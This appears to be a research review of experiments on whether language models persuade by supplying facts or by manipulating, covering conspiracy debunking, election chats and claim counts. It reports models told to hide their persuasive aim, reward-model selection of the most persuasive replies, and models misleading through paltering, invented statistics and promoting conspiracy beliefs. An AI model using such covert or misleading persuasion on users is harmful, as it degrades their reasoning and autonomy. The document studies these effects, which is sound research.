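# Do language models persuade by informing and tailoring, or by manipulating? What the experiments show

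## What separates persuasion from manipulation, and how do experiments measure either?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large amounts of text and can change people's minds in conversation. In probably the largest public set of experiments so far, 19 models argued politics with British adults and moved their opinions by around 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, according to Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. The researchers attribute much of this shift to the facts the models supplied, and other teams have reached similar conclusions. Information about the listener made the models only slightly more persuasive.

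How reassuring this is depends on what manipulation is and what the experiments record, even though giving people facts seems like the opposite of tricking them.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) sorts the ways one party can influence another. Coercion works through incentives that leave no real choice, such as a threat of violence. Exploitation takes unjust advantage of a person's circumstances. Persuasion shapes a person's beliefs or actions in a way they could, at least in theory, resist.

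Persuasion in this sense includes both rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the listener's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief.

Suppose a model has instructions to get an elderly man to take a flu vaccine. If it gives him the trial results and the risk at his age, that is rational persuasion. If it dwells on the chance that a grandchild might die, far more than the danger warrants, that is manipulation, even if no sentence is false. If it invents a death toll, that is deception. If the care home that runs the model threatens to evict him if he refuses, that is coercion.

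Some writers, including Simon, use "persuasion" only for the rational kind. The broader sense suits the experiments better, because a rating scale shows the same change whether an argument or a trick caused it. Real conversations also mix the two. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that their distinction is "hard to sustain in practice", and give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same conversation.

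### What makes influence manipulative

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. Robert Noggle's survey *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) groups the proposed definitions by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Subliminal advertising, if it worked the way people imagine, would bypass reason. Iago uses trickery when he feeds Othello false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone does neither, since the parent knows what is going on. Defining manipulation as pressure would include the teenager but exclude Iago.

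Noggle's Mistake Account (2025) tries to combine trickery and pressure. It holds that manipulation works by inducing a mistake, either a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or excessive fear, or a choice that goes against the person's better judgement.

Another influential account distinguishes manipulation from persuasion by whether the influence is hidden. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as the covert use of information technology to steer someone's decisions by targeting weaknesses in how they make them. They argue that people can lose money this way, but that the deeper harm is to their autonomy.

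In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk rejects the concealment test with a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father thinks the city is too dangerous and tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear, knowing how guilty this will make her feel. She cancels. Her father has manipulated her without hiding anything. Klenk instead defines manipulation as careless influence, in which the manipulator picks a method without caring whether it shows the other person a good reason to do what the manipulator wants. *Rethinking Manipulation* replaces "careless" with "indifferent", because "careless" suggested laziness and many manipulators scheme with great care.

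Whether a language model's persuasion counts as manipulation can depend on the definition. In some conversations from the British experiments reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a model drafted at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on earlier transcripts, picked the one with the largest predicted effect on opinion. By Klenk's standard, this procedure looks manipulative whatever the chosen reply contains, because no step checks whether the reply gives the listener a good reason. By the standard of El-Sayed and colleagues, a reply that offers relevant facts and sound argument is rational persuasion, however it was chosen.

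### Harm from the process, harm from the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm, which comes from a method that bypasses the listener's reasoning or exploits a bias, from outcome harm, which comes from a result that leaves someone worse off.

Manipulation and harm can each occur without the other. A model may give a person sound arguments for a healthier diet, and the person may go on to develop an eating disorder. Conversely, Noggle imagines a woman who is wavering in her decision to leave an abusive partner. A friend manipulates her into sticking to it, and she is better off. Noggle still finds it plausible that the friend did something a little wrong, because it would have been better to help her honestly.

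*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from a Google DeepMind team, uses two measurements as proxies for process harm and outcome harm. Propensity, the proxy for process harm, is how often a model uses observable manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt. Efficacy, the proxy for outcome harm, is how much people's beliefs or actions change afterwards.

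Both measures are proxies. Efficacy rises just as much when a good argument succeeds, so the team calls it "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" efficacy. The team also could not ethically steer participants into serious harm, so it used small stakes. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, focuses mainly on significant harm.

### The standard experiment

Most of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from one design. In the version that Hackenburg and colleagues used, it runs like this:

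1. Adults sign up on a paid survey site, pass a short writing test and answer questions about themselves.
2. A computer gives each person a political issue at random. The person rates agreement with a position on it, from 0 to 100, and explains the rating in writing.
3. The computer then decides, again at random, whether the person will meet a persuasive model, and if so which model and under which instructions.
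4. People in the treatment group chat with the model, which argues for a fixed position. They must stay for at least two turns and may continue for up to ten. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.
5. Everyone rates the same issue again, and the researchers compare the groups.

Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in everything except the treatment. Without a comparison group, the second rating would be hard to interpret, because people often give a different number the second time. Those who start near the top of a scale tend to give a lower rating later, whatever happens in between, which is called regression to the mean.

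This is a particular risk in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), which covers conspiracy theories that participants named themselves and includes only people who rated their theory at 50 or above. Its second study therefore included a control group that chatted with a model about a neutral subject, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. Belief in the conspiracy theories fell by 1.4 points in that group, though the model had not argued against them.

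In an invented example, eight people rate the statement "The city should ban cars from its centre". Four then talk to a model that argues for the ban, and the other four talk to a model about cats and dogs.

| Person | Conversation | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Car ban | 30 | 38 | +8 |
| B | Car ban | 45 | 57 | +12 |
| C | Car ban | 60 | 66 | +6 |
| D | Car ban | 65 | 79 | +14 |
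| **Average** | **Car ban** | **50** | **60** | **+10** |
| E | Cats and dogs | 35 | 37 | +2 |
| F | Cats and dogs | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| G | Cats and dogs | 55 | 60 | +5 |
| H | Cats and dogs | 70 | 71 | +1 |
| **Average** | **Cats and dogs** | **50** | **52** | **+2** |

The people who discussed the ban moved by 10 points, but they would probably have moved by 2 points anyway. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings, 60 minus 52, or 8 percentage points (pp). Both groups in this example start at exactly 50, but real groups rarely match exactly, so researchers compare the final ratings and adjust for the starting ones.

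The share of people who change sides can differ from the effect size. In the example the effect was 8 pp, but one person in four changed sides (B, who went from 45 to 57). The others who discussed the ban either moved further in the direction they already leaned or stayed opposed. Simon compares a shift of about 10 points to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine.

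### Isolating an ingredient

The design shows that a conversation worked. To learn which part of it did the work, researchers have several options.

- They can remove the ingredient. Costello and colleagues told one version of their model to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, and assigned participants to that version or the ordinary one at random.
- They can instruct the model to use more of it. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models one of eight sets of instructions at random. One was an information prompt, which told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence; others called for storytelling or for appeals to the listener's moral values.
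- They can cap it. Costello and colleagues told another version to keep its replies "as short as possible while still being persuasive", which halved the number of words. This assignment was random too.
- They can code the transcripts, by counting the fact-checkable claims or by rating how much storytelling each reply contains. This yields only correlations. A curious listener may draw more claims out of the model and also be readier to move, and then claims and persuasion would rise together without one causing the other.
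- They can ask participants. Costello and colleagues asked people whose belief had fallen what they found persuasive, and asked the rest why they were unmoved. The answers again only correlate with the change, and they depend on how well people understand their own minds.

Randomising the instructions given to a model doesn't isolate the effect of a single technique, because an instruction changes several things at once. When Costello and colleagues told the model not to use evidence, it used analogies, stories and appeals to feeling instead. They caution that their "facts" combine specific claims, cited sources and precision, which the instruction removed together. When asked to be brief, the model cut its friendly, rapport-building material much more than its evidence.

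Hackenburg and colleagues averaged the number of claims and the final opinion for each set of instructions, then checked whether instructions that produced more claims also produced more persuasion. Because participants were assigned to instructions at random, differences in their curiosity don't bias the comparison. But the instructions may have differed in some other way that affected persuasion.

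Sample size also limits what these experiments can show, especially when researchers report that removing something made no difference. In the first study by Costello and colleagues, the ordinary conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points, but comparisons between versions could reliably detect only gaps of at least 6 or 7 points, so the study could easily have missed an ingredient that contributed 3 points.

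### Using facts and respecting reasoning

A model can use facts and still fail to respect the listener's reasoning. Experiments usually measure fact use by claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. This count includes false claims, such as invented statistics, even though El-Sayed and colleagues class misrepresentation as manipulation.

Accurate claims can also mislead. Noggle points out that someone who gives only correct information might still manipulate through the choice of what to include, and El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the mechanisms of AI persuasion. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a model told to use only accurate claims still raised belief in conspiracy theories, though far less than a model without that limit. It appeared to do this by paltering, which means misleading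 people with true statements. El-Sayed and colleagues also count arguments in technical language that the listener cannot follow as manipulation disguised as rational persuasion. A rapid run of statistics that nobody could check during a nine-minute chat may come close to this.

Conversely, a message without facts can leave a person's reasoning intact. Noggle's examples are graphic warnings about smoking and appeals to the Golden Rule, which ask people to imagine being treated the same way. So Costello and colleagues did not necessarily make their model manipulative by barring it from using evidence. It most often asked people to think about those the events had affected, such as the victims and first responders of 9/11. Philosophers would disagree about whether that is manipulation.

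Before-and-after ratings do not show whether listeners weigh the facts they hear. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) argue in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* that some of the change researchers credit to the quality of a machine's arguments may instead reflect deference to it as an authority.

Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments and found that people who trusted AI more also changed their views more, by about 2 points for each step on a seven-point trust scale. Deference to the AI would produce this pattern, but it is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because people with low trust still moved by nearly 11 points relative to the control group. Telling participants in advance that the model would try to change their minds did not detectably weaken the effect, which counts against the idea that it depends on hiding the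 model's purpose.

These checks are indirect, and the more direct methods can miss subtle manipulation. Participants cannot report an influence they never noticed. Raters who look for manipulative cues can mark a guilt appeal, but they have little to mark in a palter, where every sentence is true and the model misleads by leaving things out.

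## Does the persuasion disappear when the facts are taken out?

The idea that language models persuade through facts grew out of research on conspiracy theories, where many psychologists expected that facts would not change believers' minds. They thought people believed in secret plots because the belief met a need, such as a need for control, certainty or a feeling of being unusual, or because it tied them to a group, and that such people would ignore contrary evidence or explain it away. Earlier attempts to debunk conspiracy theories among believers had mostly failed, which seemed to support this view.

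Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), suspected that earlier rebuttals of conspiracy theories had been too general. Committed believers often know a lot about their theory, and two people can believe the same theory because of different evidence. A standard rebuttal doesn't address most of what either of them finds convincing, whereas a language model can answer the evidence each person raises.

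In the experiments, Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and gave their reasons. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed the description into one statement, which the person rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers then gave the model the person's rating and reasons and told it to "very effectively persuade" the person to drop the belief. After three rounds of conversation, which took 8.4 minutes on average, the person rated the statement again. A control group chatted with the model about an unrelated subject.

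Across 2,190 believers, the conversations cut belief by about 20%, and the drop was still there two months later. Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first study, and by 12.3 points more in the second. The conversations also reduced belief that fraud had decided the 2020 US presidential election (by 10.6 points) and belief in theories about COVID-19 (by 11.8). Among people who called their theory extremely important to how they saw the world, the effect shrank to 5.8 points, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 11.4.

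Robbie Sutton, a University of Kent psychologist quoted in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, doesn't think this refutes the psychological account. He compares a conspiracy theory to junk food, which leaves people hungry, and argues that the longings behind the belief remain. He also points out, correctly, that most participants still believed their theory afterwards. In the first study, 27.4% of the people who had the debunking conversation ended below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. But the needs account, at least in its strong form, predicted that evidence would hardly move believers, and something in these conversations moved them a good deal.

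The 2024 experiments could not show that evidence was what persuaded people, because the model could use any method of persuasion. Besides supplying facts, it had each person's reasons, argued with them directly and stayed patient.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

For *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues ran the debunking conversation, this time with GPT-4, in eight versions and divided 1,297 people among them at random. Researchers call each version an arm of the experiment. Besides the ordinary conversation, the arms included these:

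- **Warning:** the researchers told participants that the AI aimed to change their minds.
- **Debate:** they asked participants to debate the AI.
- **Information only:** the model offered factual information without otherwise trying to persuade.
- **Brevity:** the model kept its explanations concise.
- **No counterevidence:** the model tried to persuade but could not present any evidence against the theory.

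The debunking effect persisted with the warning, the debate, the bare information and the shorter replies. It disappeared only when the model had to persuade without counterevidence. The most telling comparison is between that arm and the information-only arm, because it separates the effect of facts from the effect of trying to persuade. The model still changed minds when it gave information without trying to persuade.

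The experiment split 1,297 people across eight arms, or about 160 per arm, which is too few to rule out modest differences between them. It therefore supports the claim that only the failed arm made a large difference, but it doesn't show that the other arms were equally good.

### Why the mediation analysis counts for less

Costello and colleagues also used a mediation analysis to look for the reason within the conversations. This method estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate step, here the tactics the model used. It multiplies how much the treatment changes the use of a tactic by how much belief changes with the use of that tactic. In an invented example, if the treatment raises a model's use of reasoning by half a unit, and each unit is associated with a 10-point drop in belief, then reasoning accounts for 5 points of the effect. Among the tactics the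 researchers examined, those based on reasoning were the only significant mediator.

Random assignment protects only half of that calculation from bias. The experiment randomised the model's instructions but not its tactics, which emerged from its exchange with each participant. Participants who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to weigh evidence against one's own views, changed their minds more. If they also drew more reasoning out of the model, the analysis would attribute to that reasoning a change that was partly due to the participants themselves.

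A mediation analysis can also miss an ingredient that matters. If the model was equally polite to everyone, politeness could not explain any difference between participants, however much the persuasion depended on it. The no-counterevidence arm avoids both problems because it compares randomly assigned groups and does not rely on measuring what happened in each conversation. The mediation analysis has different weaknesses but also pointed to the AI's evidence, which most participants credited when they felt persuaded.

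### Three elections and a ballot question

A conspiracy theory is a claim about what happened, so it is perhaps unsurprising that evidence bears on it, but choosing a candidate also involves loyalty, trust and values. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, including Costello, Pennycook and Rand, tested whether the method worked for that choice too.

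In late August and early September 2024, 2,306 Americans chatted for three rounds with a model that promoted either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Before and afterwards, they rated their preference on a scale from 0 (strongly Harris) to 100 (strongly Trump). The study had no control conversation, so its main estimate, 2.9 points, is the gap between the two groups and combines the effects of both models. Participants also became 2.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris that day after talking to the pro-Harris model, and 1.4 points more likely to say they would vote for Trump after talking to the pro-Trump model.

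Opinions moved much further in the team's 501-person experiment on a less familiar question, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among people without extreme views, those who talked to a model arguing for "yes" ended 22.7 points more in favour of the measure than those whose model argued for "no". When the model argued against their view, strong opponents moved 14.8 points towards "yes" compared with a control group that discussed cats and dogs, and strong supporters moved 5.6 points towards "no".

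To find out what made the models persuasive, Lin and colleagues listed 27 strategies, including evidence, storytelling, politeness, name-calling and stirring up anger. Some came from a review of political campaigns' own experiments, and others from a model asked how it would persuade voters. Two other models scored each conversation 0, 0.5 or 1 for each strategy. In a lasso regression, which discards predictors that add little, using facts was among the strategies most strongly associated with larger changes of preference.

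The team left out one candidate strategy, answering objections, because a model can answer objections only if the listener raises them, and listeners who raise them probably differ from others in how persuadable they are. The same worry applies, less acutely, to the strategies that stayed in. In the published peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, an anonymous referee makes this complaint more generally, saying that observing the AI use a strategy gives only correlational evidence and that the researchers should randomise the strategies.

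### What happened when the researchers barred facts

Lin and colleagues ran two more experiments, before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, in which they told some versions of the model to leave out certain elements of persuasion. In Canada, 1,530 people talked to a model promoting either Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre. The model had its ordinary instructions for 766 of them and was told not to use facts or evidence for the other 764. In Poland, 2,118 people talked to a model promoting either Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki under one of four sets of instructions. Of these, 523 got the ordinary version and 539 got the no-facts version.

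The table gives the average movement towards the candidate the model promoted, in points on the 0 to 100 scale.

| Candidate promoted | Ordinary instructions | Facts barred |
|---|---|---|
| Carney (Canada) | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Poilievre (Canada) | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| **Gap between the two Canadian groups** | **10.0** | **4.2** |
| Trzaskowski (Poland) | 5.2 | 1.9 |
| Nawrocki (Poland) | 5.2 | 0.4 |
| **Gap between the two Polish groups** | **9.9** | **2.2** |

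Barring the use of facts cut the gap by 59% in Canada and 78% in Poland. Both reductions are statistically significant, but their size is uncertain, with confidence intervals of 2.5 to 9.3 points in Canada and 3.7 to 11.8 points in Poland.

The persuasion did not disappear entirely. Based on the published standard errors, the remaining gap in Canada was roughly 2 to 6.5 points, so a model without facts still changed some minds. The remaining gap in Poland could be zero. Debunking without evidence had no detectable effect. The difference from Canada may reflect the subject, since a warm metaphor can make a candidate more attractive but does little to show that the moon landing took place. Nobody has tested that explanation directly.

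Lin and colleagues also report that the pro-Nawrocki model, when barred from using facts, pushed Nawrocki's own supporters 3.3 points towards his opponent. This is weak evidence that the model caused the shift, because the Polish experiment had no neutral control group and people who start near the end of a scale tend to drift towards the middle anyway.

The results for voting intention are less consistent. In Canada, barring the pro-Poilievre model from using facts cut its gain from 7.2 to 2.5 percentage points. The reduction for the pro-Carney model was not statistically significant, nor were the reductions for either candidate in the first round of the Polish vote. A choice between parties is a coarser measure than a 100-point scale, so experiments of this size are less able to detect effects with it.

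The Polish experiment also shows why the referee was right to ask for randomisation. In the American conversations, responding to a person's own concerns had strongly predicted persuasion. When the team told the Polish models to ignore those concerns, the gap shrank by 1.6 points, which chance could easily explain. Facts passed both tests, whereas personalisation passed only the correlational one. (The American election may simply have been different, as the team acknowledges.)

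### What else the instruction removed

Another referee called the wording of the no-facts prompt "extremely lobotomizing". The prompt told the model to discuss a candidate's qualifications but to avoid specific facts about them. It also forbade "rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations, and/or reason-based persuasion strategies". The referee wondered whether a model could write anything meaningful with these instructions.

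Lin and colleagues replied that they had copied the approach from the no-counterevidence arm of *Just the Facts*, and that the models had responded by switching to stories, rapport and enthusiasm. In one of the sample replies they added to the paper, the model compares Carney to a seasoned captain steering a ship through turbulent waters, and then to a skilled gardener who keeps the economy healthy. The reply is coherent and makes a case of sorts, but it is vague enough to fit almost any politician.

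The samples support the referee's underlying point, since the instruction removed much more than facts. In the coded transcripts, the no-facts models also made fewer pre-emptive counter-arguments and asked fewer questions that invited the listener to think. The ordinary prompt told the model to address concerns and counter-arguments, and the no-facts prompt dropped that line. So the experiment doesn't show how much of the lost persuasion was due to the missing facts and how much to the missing arguments.

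The no-facts conversations also still contained some facts. The team's accuracy check covered 2,978 statements from the ordinary Canadian conversations and about 1,500 from the no-facts conversations, which had almost the same number of participants. If those counts reflect what the models wrote, the instruction cut the number of checkable statements by about half, and the remaining facts may account for part of the persuasion that survived in Canada.

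The Polish experiment offers some evidence that the no-facts prompt did not weaken the model's persuasion simply by being long and restrictive. The prompt that barred personalisation was just as strict. It also contained orders in capital letters and a notice that the model was taking part in a research study, and it told the model not to adjust its tone or content to the other person's reactions. Yet conversations under that prompt lost little of their effect, which makes it more likely that the loss in the no-facts version came from removing the facts.

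In the information-only arm of *Just the Facts*, facts worked without an open attempt to persuade, which helps with the remaining ambiguity. But facts that bear on a person's own reasons already work partly as an argument. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports an experiment with 789 Americans after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. A conversation with a model lowered conspiracy beliefs more than a control treatment, in which some participants read a static fact sheet about the attack and others chatted about something else. This suggests that facts on a page, unconnected to what the reader believes, do less than facts in an exchange. Pennycook told MIT Sloan that evidence matters more than researchers had thought, "so long as it is actually related to people's beliefs".

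A cleaner experiment would separate facts from reasoning. One model could reason without specifics, for example by asking how thousands of conspirators could all have kept a secret. Another could list relevant facts and leave the person to draw the conclusion. Until someone runs that comparison, the safest reading of the conditions that removed facts is that most of the persuasion comes from factual argument, which combines facts and reasoning.

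We can also learn only a limited amount about other kinds of persuasion by banning facts. A human campaigner who avoids statistics can still tell a true story about a neighbour who lost her home, with names and dates. The no-facts models could not use specifics, so they told stories about ships and gardens. Their failure shows that current models persuade poorly without facts, but not that emotional or narrative persuasion is weak. A model trained to tell moving stories might do better.

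### Were the models factual only because of their instructions?

In their signed referee report, political communication researchers Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai raised a different problem. The prompts told the models to be respectful and fact-based, so it was unsurprising that the models were polite and factual.

In the fourth version of Lin and colleagues' Polish experiment, 538 people talked to a model that had a goal but no advice on how to achieve it. It used almost the same strategies as the model with the ordinary instructions, but told fewer stories. The gap between the two candidates' groups was 1.8 points smaller than with those instructions, but the difference was not significant.

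This largely answers the objection, with two reservations. The stripped-down prompt still asked for an "engaging and informative" conversation, which mildly encourages the use of facts. And although the team calculated that the data favoured "no difference" over "some difference" by about 24 to 1, the confidence interval runs from a loss of 6.3 points to a gain of 2.7, so a substantial loss remains possible. These models seem to use facts without much prompting, but it is less certain how much the advice improved their persuasion.

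In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published alongside the paper, Vargiu and Nai (2025) note that the models seldom used emotional appeals or explicit calls to vote, and were less persuasive when they did. The rarity weakens this comparison, because transcripts with few attempts to make people angry contain little information about whether anger works.

### Does it matter who supplies the facts?

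Perhaps facts persuade in these experiments because they come from a machine. People may see a machine as knowledgeable and impartial, and accept claims from it that they would dispute from a person. Psychologists call this the machine heuristic, and one of the referees suggested that Lin and colleagues discuss it.

*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports an experiment in which a model used facts and evidence to argue against the beliefs of 955 people, who each held either a conspiracy belief or some other poorly supported belief. The researchers randomly varied whether they described the model as an AI tool or a human expert, and whether they gave it a human-like tone. Confidence in the beliefs fell in every group, with no significant differences between groups.

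The facts therefore persuaded people even when they were not attributed to an AI. But a human expert is also an authority, so the result does not show whether people were weighing the evidence or deferring to someone who seemed knowledgeable. Attributing the facts to a neighbour or party activist would have been a harder test. The study also split its participants among four combinations of label and tone, with fewer than 250 in each, so it could have missed a modest difference.

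*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* gives a tighter estimate from a separate experiment on written policy messages. Researchers showed people AI-written arguments with an AI label, a human label or no label. The messages moved opinion by 9.7 points on average. The AI label lowered the effect by 1.0 point compared with the human label (confidence interval from a 2.9-point decrease to a 0.8-point increase). The small difference does not come from people ignoring the labels, since 95% of those shown the AI label and 89% of those shown the human label believed it.

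Perceived impartiality may matter more than whether the source is human. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* had ChatGPT argue against economic misconceptions in three-round conversations, and found that it persuaded less when people saw it as politically biased. This is relevant to the American election experiment because, according to that experiment's supplement, the researchers told participants beforehand that the AI was neutral and that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact. They disclosed the instruction to persuade in the debriefing afterwards. A press summary from Nature Asia (2025) instead describes participants as aware that the AI would try to persuade them.

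The election experiments did not include voters who knew that the chatbot worked for the other party's campaign. Such voters would have a stronger reason to distrust its facts than the forewarned participants in *Just the Facts* had.

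## Do models persuade more because they supply more claims?

The experiments that barred facts compared models that argued from evidence with models that used little or none. They don't show whether a model that makes twenty claims in a conversation persuades better than one that makes five. The largest body of evidence on this comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the British experiments published in *Science* in December 2025, because the researchers counted the claims.

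Between December 2024 and May 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people. Participants discussed 707 political positions, on subjects from tax rates to police use of facial recognition, with 19 models. These ranged from one small enough to run on a laptop to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were among the most advanced commercial systems of the time. To measure claim density, the team used GPT-4o to identify fact-checkable claims in more than 91,000 persuasive conversations, and it found 466,769. On a sample of 198 messages, its counts correlated closely (0.87) with those of two professional fact-checkers.

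### Eight sets of instructions

Every persuasive model was instructed to win the person over to a given position without revealing that aim, and was then randomly assigned one of eight strategies. The table shows how much more or less persuasive each strategy was than the plain prompt, averaged over all the studies. It also shows how many claims the models made with each strategy in the third study, which used only commercial models.

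| Prompt | What it told the model to do | Effect against the plain prompt (pp) | Claims per conversation (third study) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Lead with new facts, data and studies | +2.3 | 21.8 |
| Mixed | Choose freely among the other strategies | +1.4 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Pile up arguments and rebut objections | +1.3 | 12.8 |
| Social norms | Show that similar or respected people agree | 0.0 | 12.0 |
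| Plain | "Be as persuasive as you can" | (baseline) | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | Tell emotional stories about individuals | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | Tie the position to the person's own values | −0.8 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Ask and listen first, argue later | −1.5 | 2.4 |

The information prompt had an effect of 10.60 percentage points, compared with 8.34 for the plain prompt. It had the largest effect in three of the four rounds of conversations. In the earliest round the debate prompt did slightly better, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

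The poor results for moral reframing and deep canvassing are more surprising, because both have a good record when humans use them. Deep canvassing comes from field experiments in which canvassers durably changed strangers' attitudes by listening at length before they argued. The models followed the deep canvassing prompt. They sent more messages than with the information prompt, but many of these were questions, and they made about two claims per conversation.

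A listener may value being heard by a person more than by a program, and Hackenburg and colleagues stress that they tested these strategies only when models used them. This matters for storytelling, because the prompt told the model to describe someone it had recently spoken to online, and a model has no such person to describe. GPT-4o graded 1,000 of the conversations and judged that the models mostly used their assigned strategy, but the team didn't check those grades against human judgement.

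### Gains from scale and from training

Larger models persuaded better. Across all the models, the team estimated a gain of 1.59 pp for every tenfold increase in the computation used in a model's initial, general training. The gain was 1.83 pp among open models that the team had adapted for conversation in the same way. Among commercial models, which their developers had post-trained in different and undisclosed ways, it was 0.32 pp, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85, so size may have made no difference there.

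Post-training seemed to matter more at that level. The August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, which are probably about equal in scale, differed by 3.5 pp in a direct comparison. The team estimated that a hundredfold increase in computation would add only about 3.2 pp.

The team also tried to train models to persuade. One method, supervised fine-tuning, showed a model about 9,000 of the most successful earlier conversations so that it would imitate them. It added 0.26 pp, which chance could easily explain. The other method was the one in which a second model, called a reward model, picks among several drafted replies. The team built and used it like this:

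1. The team took 56,283 earlier conversations and cut each one off at various points, after the first exchange, after the second, and so on.
2. It trained a version of GPT-4o to predict, from each unfinished conversation, how far the person's opinion would eventually move. To keep this model from learning quirks of the data, the team also made it predict things such as the person's next message.
3. In the new experiments, the reward model scored 12 candidate replies to each message, or 20 in the third study, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

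The persuading model wrote many possible replies at each turn, and a judge trained on what had worked before chose among them. This process did not train the persuading model itself.

The procedure added 2.32 pp to the persuasive effect of open models, which started at 7.3 pp. It raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, from about 6 to 9 pp, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.63 pp on average, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the reward model's selection to make much difference.

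### Counting the claims

The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to raise the number of claims they made. With prompts other than the information prompt, the newer GPT-4o made 9.4 claims per conversation and the older one made 2.9. The reward model also raised the count for the open models. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore suggested that claim density explained much of the persuasive gain from prompting and training.

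Their main test of this idea compared the average number of claims with average opinions across the eight prompts. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 pp (interval 0.23 to 0.38). The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77 (interval 0.09 to 0.99), and an earlier preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues reported 0.76 (0.05 to 0.99). With only eight prompts, the correlation could be anywhere from very weak to almost perfect, though the estimate of the slope is fairly precise.

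A second analysis covered every combination of model, training, prompt and personalisation. The number of claims each combination tended to produce accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion that the combinations caused, and 75% among commercial models.

Prompts that led more people to agree that they had "learned a lot" were also more persuasive, with a correlation of 0.90. This result doesn't depend on GPT-4o's counts of claims, which could be biased, but people who have just changed their minds may be more likely to say they learned something.

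Several results in the team's supplementary tables fit this explanation less well. In the third study, the social norms prompt produced 12 claims per conversation, nearly three times as many as the plain prompt, but persuaded less by 0.9 pp. Claims that other people agree with a position are checkable, but apparently they do little to persuade. With the information prompt, Grok 3 made 35 claims per conversation, more than any other model, and had an effect of 11.8 pp, while GPT-4.5 made 22 claims and had an effect of 15.5 pp.

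The reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models. At 0.30 pp per claim, that would account for only about 0.35 pp of the 2.32 pp gain. Unless the claims in those conversations had a much larger effect than usual, most of the gain came from something other than their number, such as better choice of claims, clearer explanation, or a closer fit with what the person had just said.

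### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

If persuasion depends heavily on the volume of information, a model should out-persuade even very skilled people, because it writes faster than anyone can type. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies of political opinion and a fourth that measured donations to charity. In the opinion studies, British adults chatted by text with a persuader about one of ten policy positions, for a median of 14 minutes, without being told whether it was a person or a machine. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all used the information prompt.

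The researchers recruited increasingly formidable human opponents:

- **Laypeople:** 132 ordinary workers from a paid survey site.
- **Tournament winners:** 87 people who had come through a four-round persuasion contest that began with 1,154 entrants.
- **Elite debaters:** 56 people who had reached at least the semi-final of a major international debating competition, among them four world champions. They chose the ten policy positions by vote, had three weeks' notice, and spent about eight paid hours on research.
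- **Coached debaters:** 43 of the same debaters, after two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI. It also showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written in their place.
- **Canvassers:** 19 professionals from a British fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 conversations behind them.

Most of them also had a financial reason to try. The best four in each group of experts or tournament winners won prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters and tournament winners earned a bonus for each conversation based on how they compared with the AI.

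| Human persuaders | Effect against the control conversation (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached debaters | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

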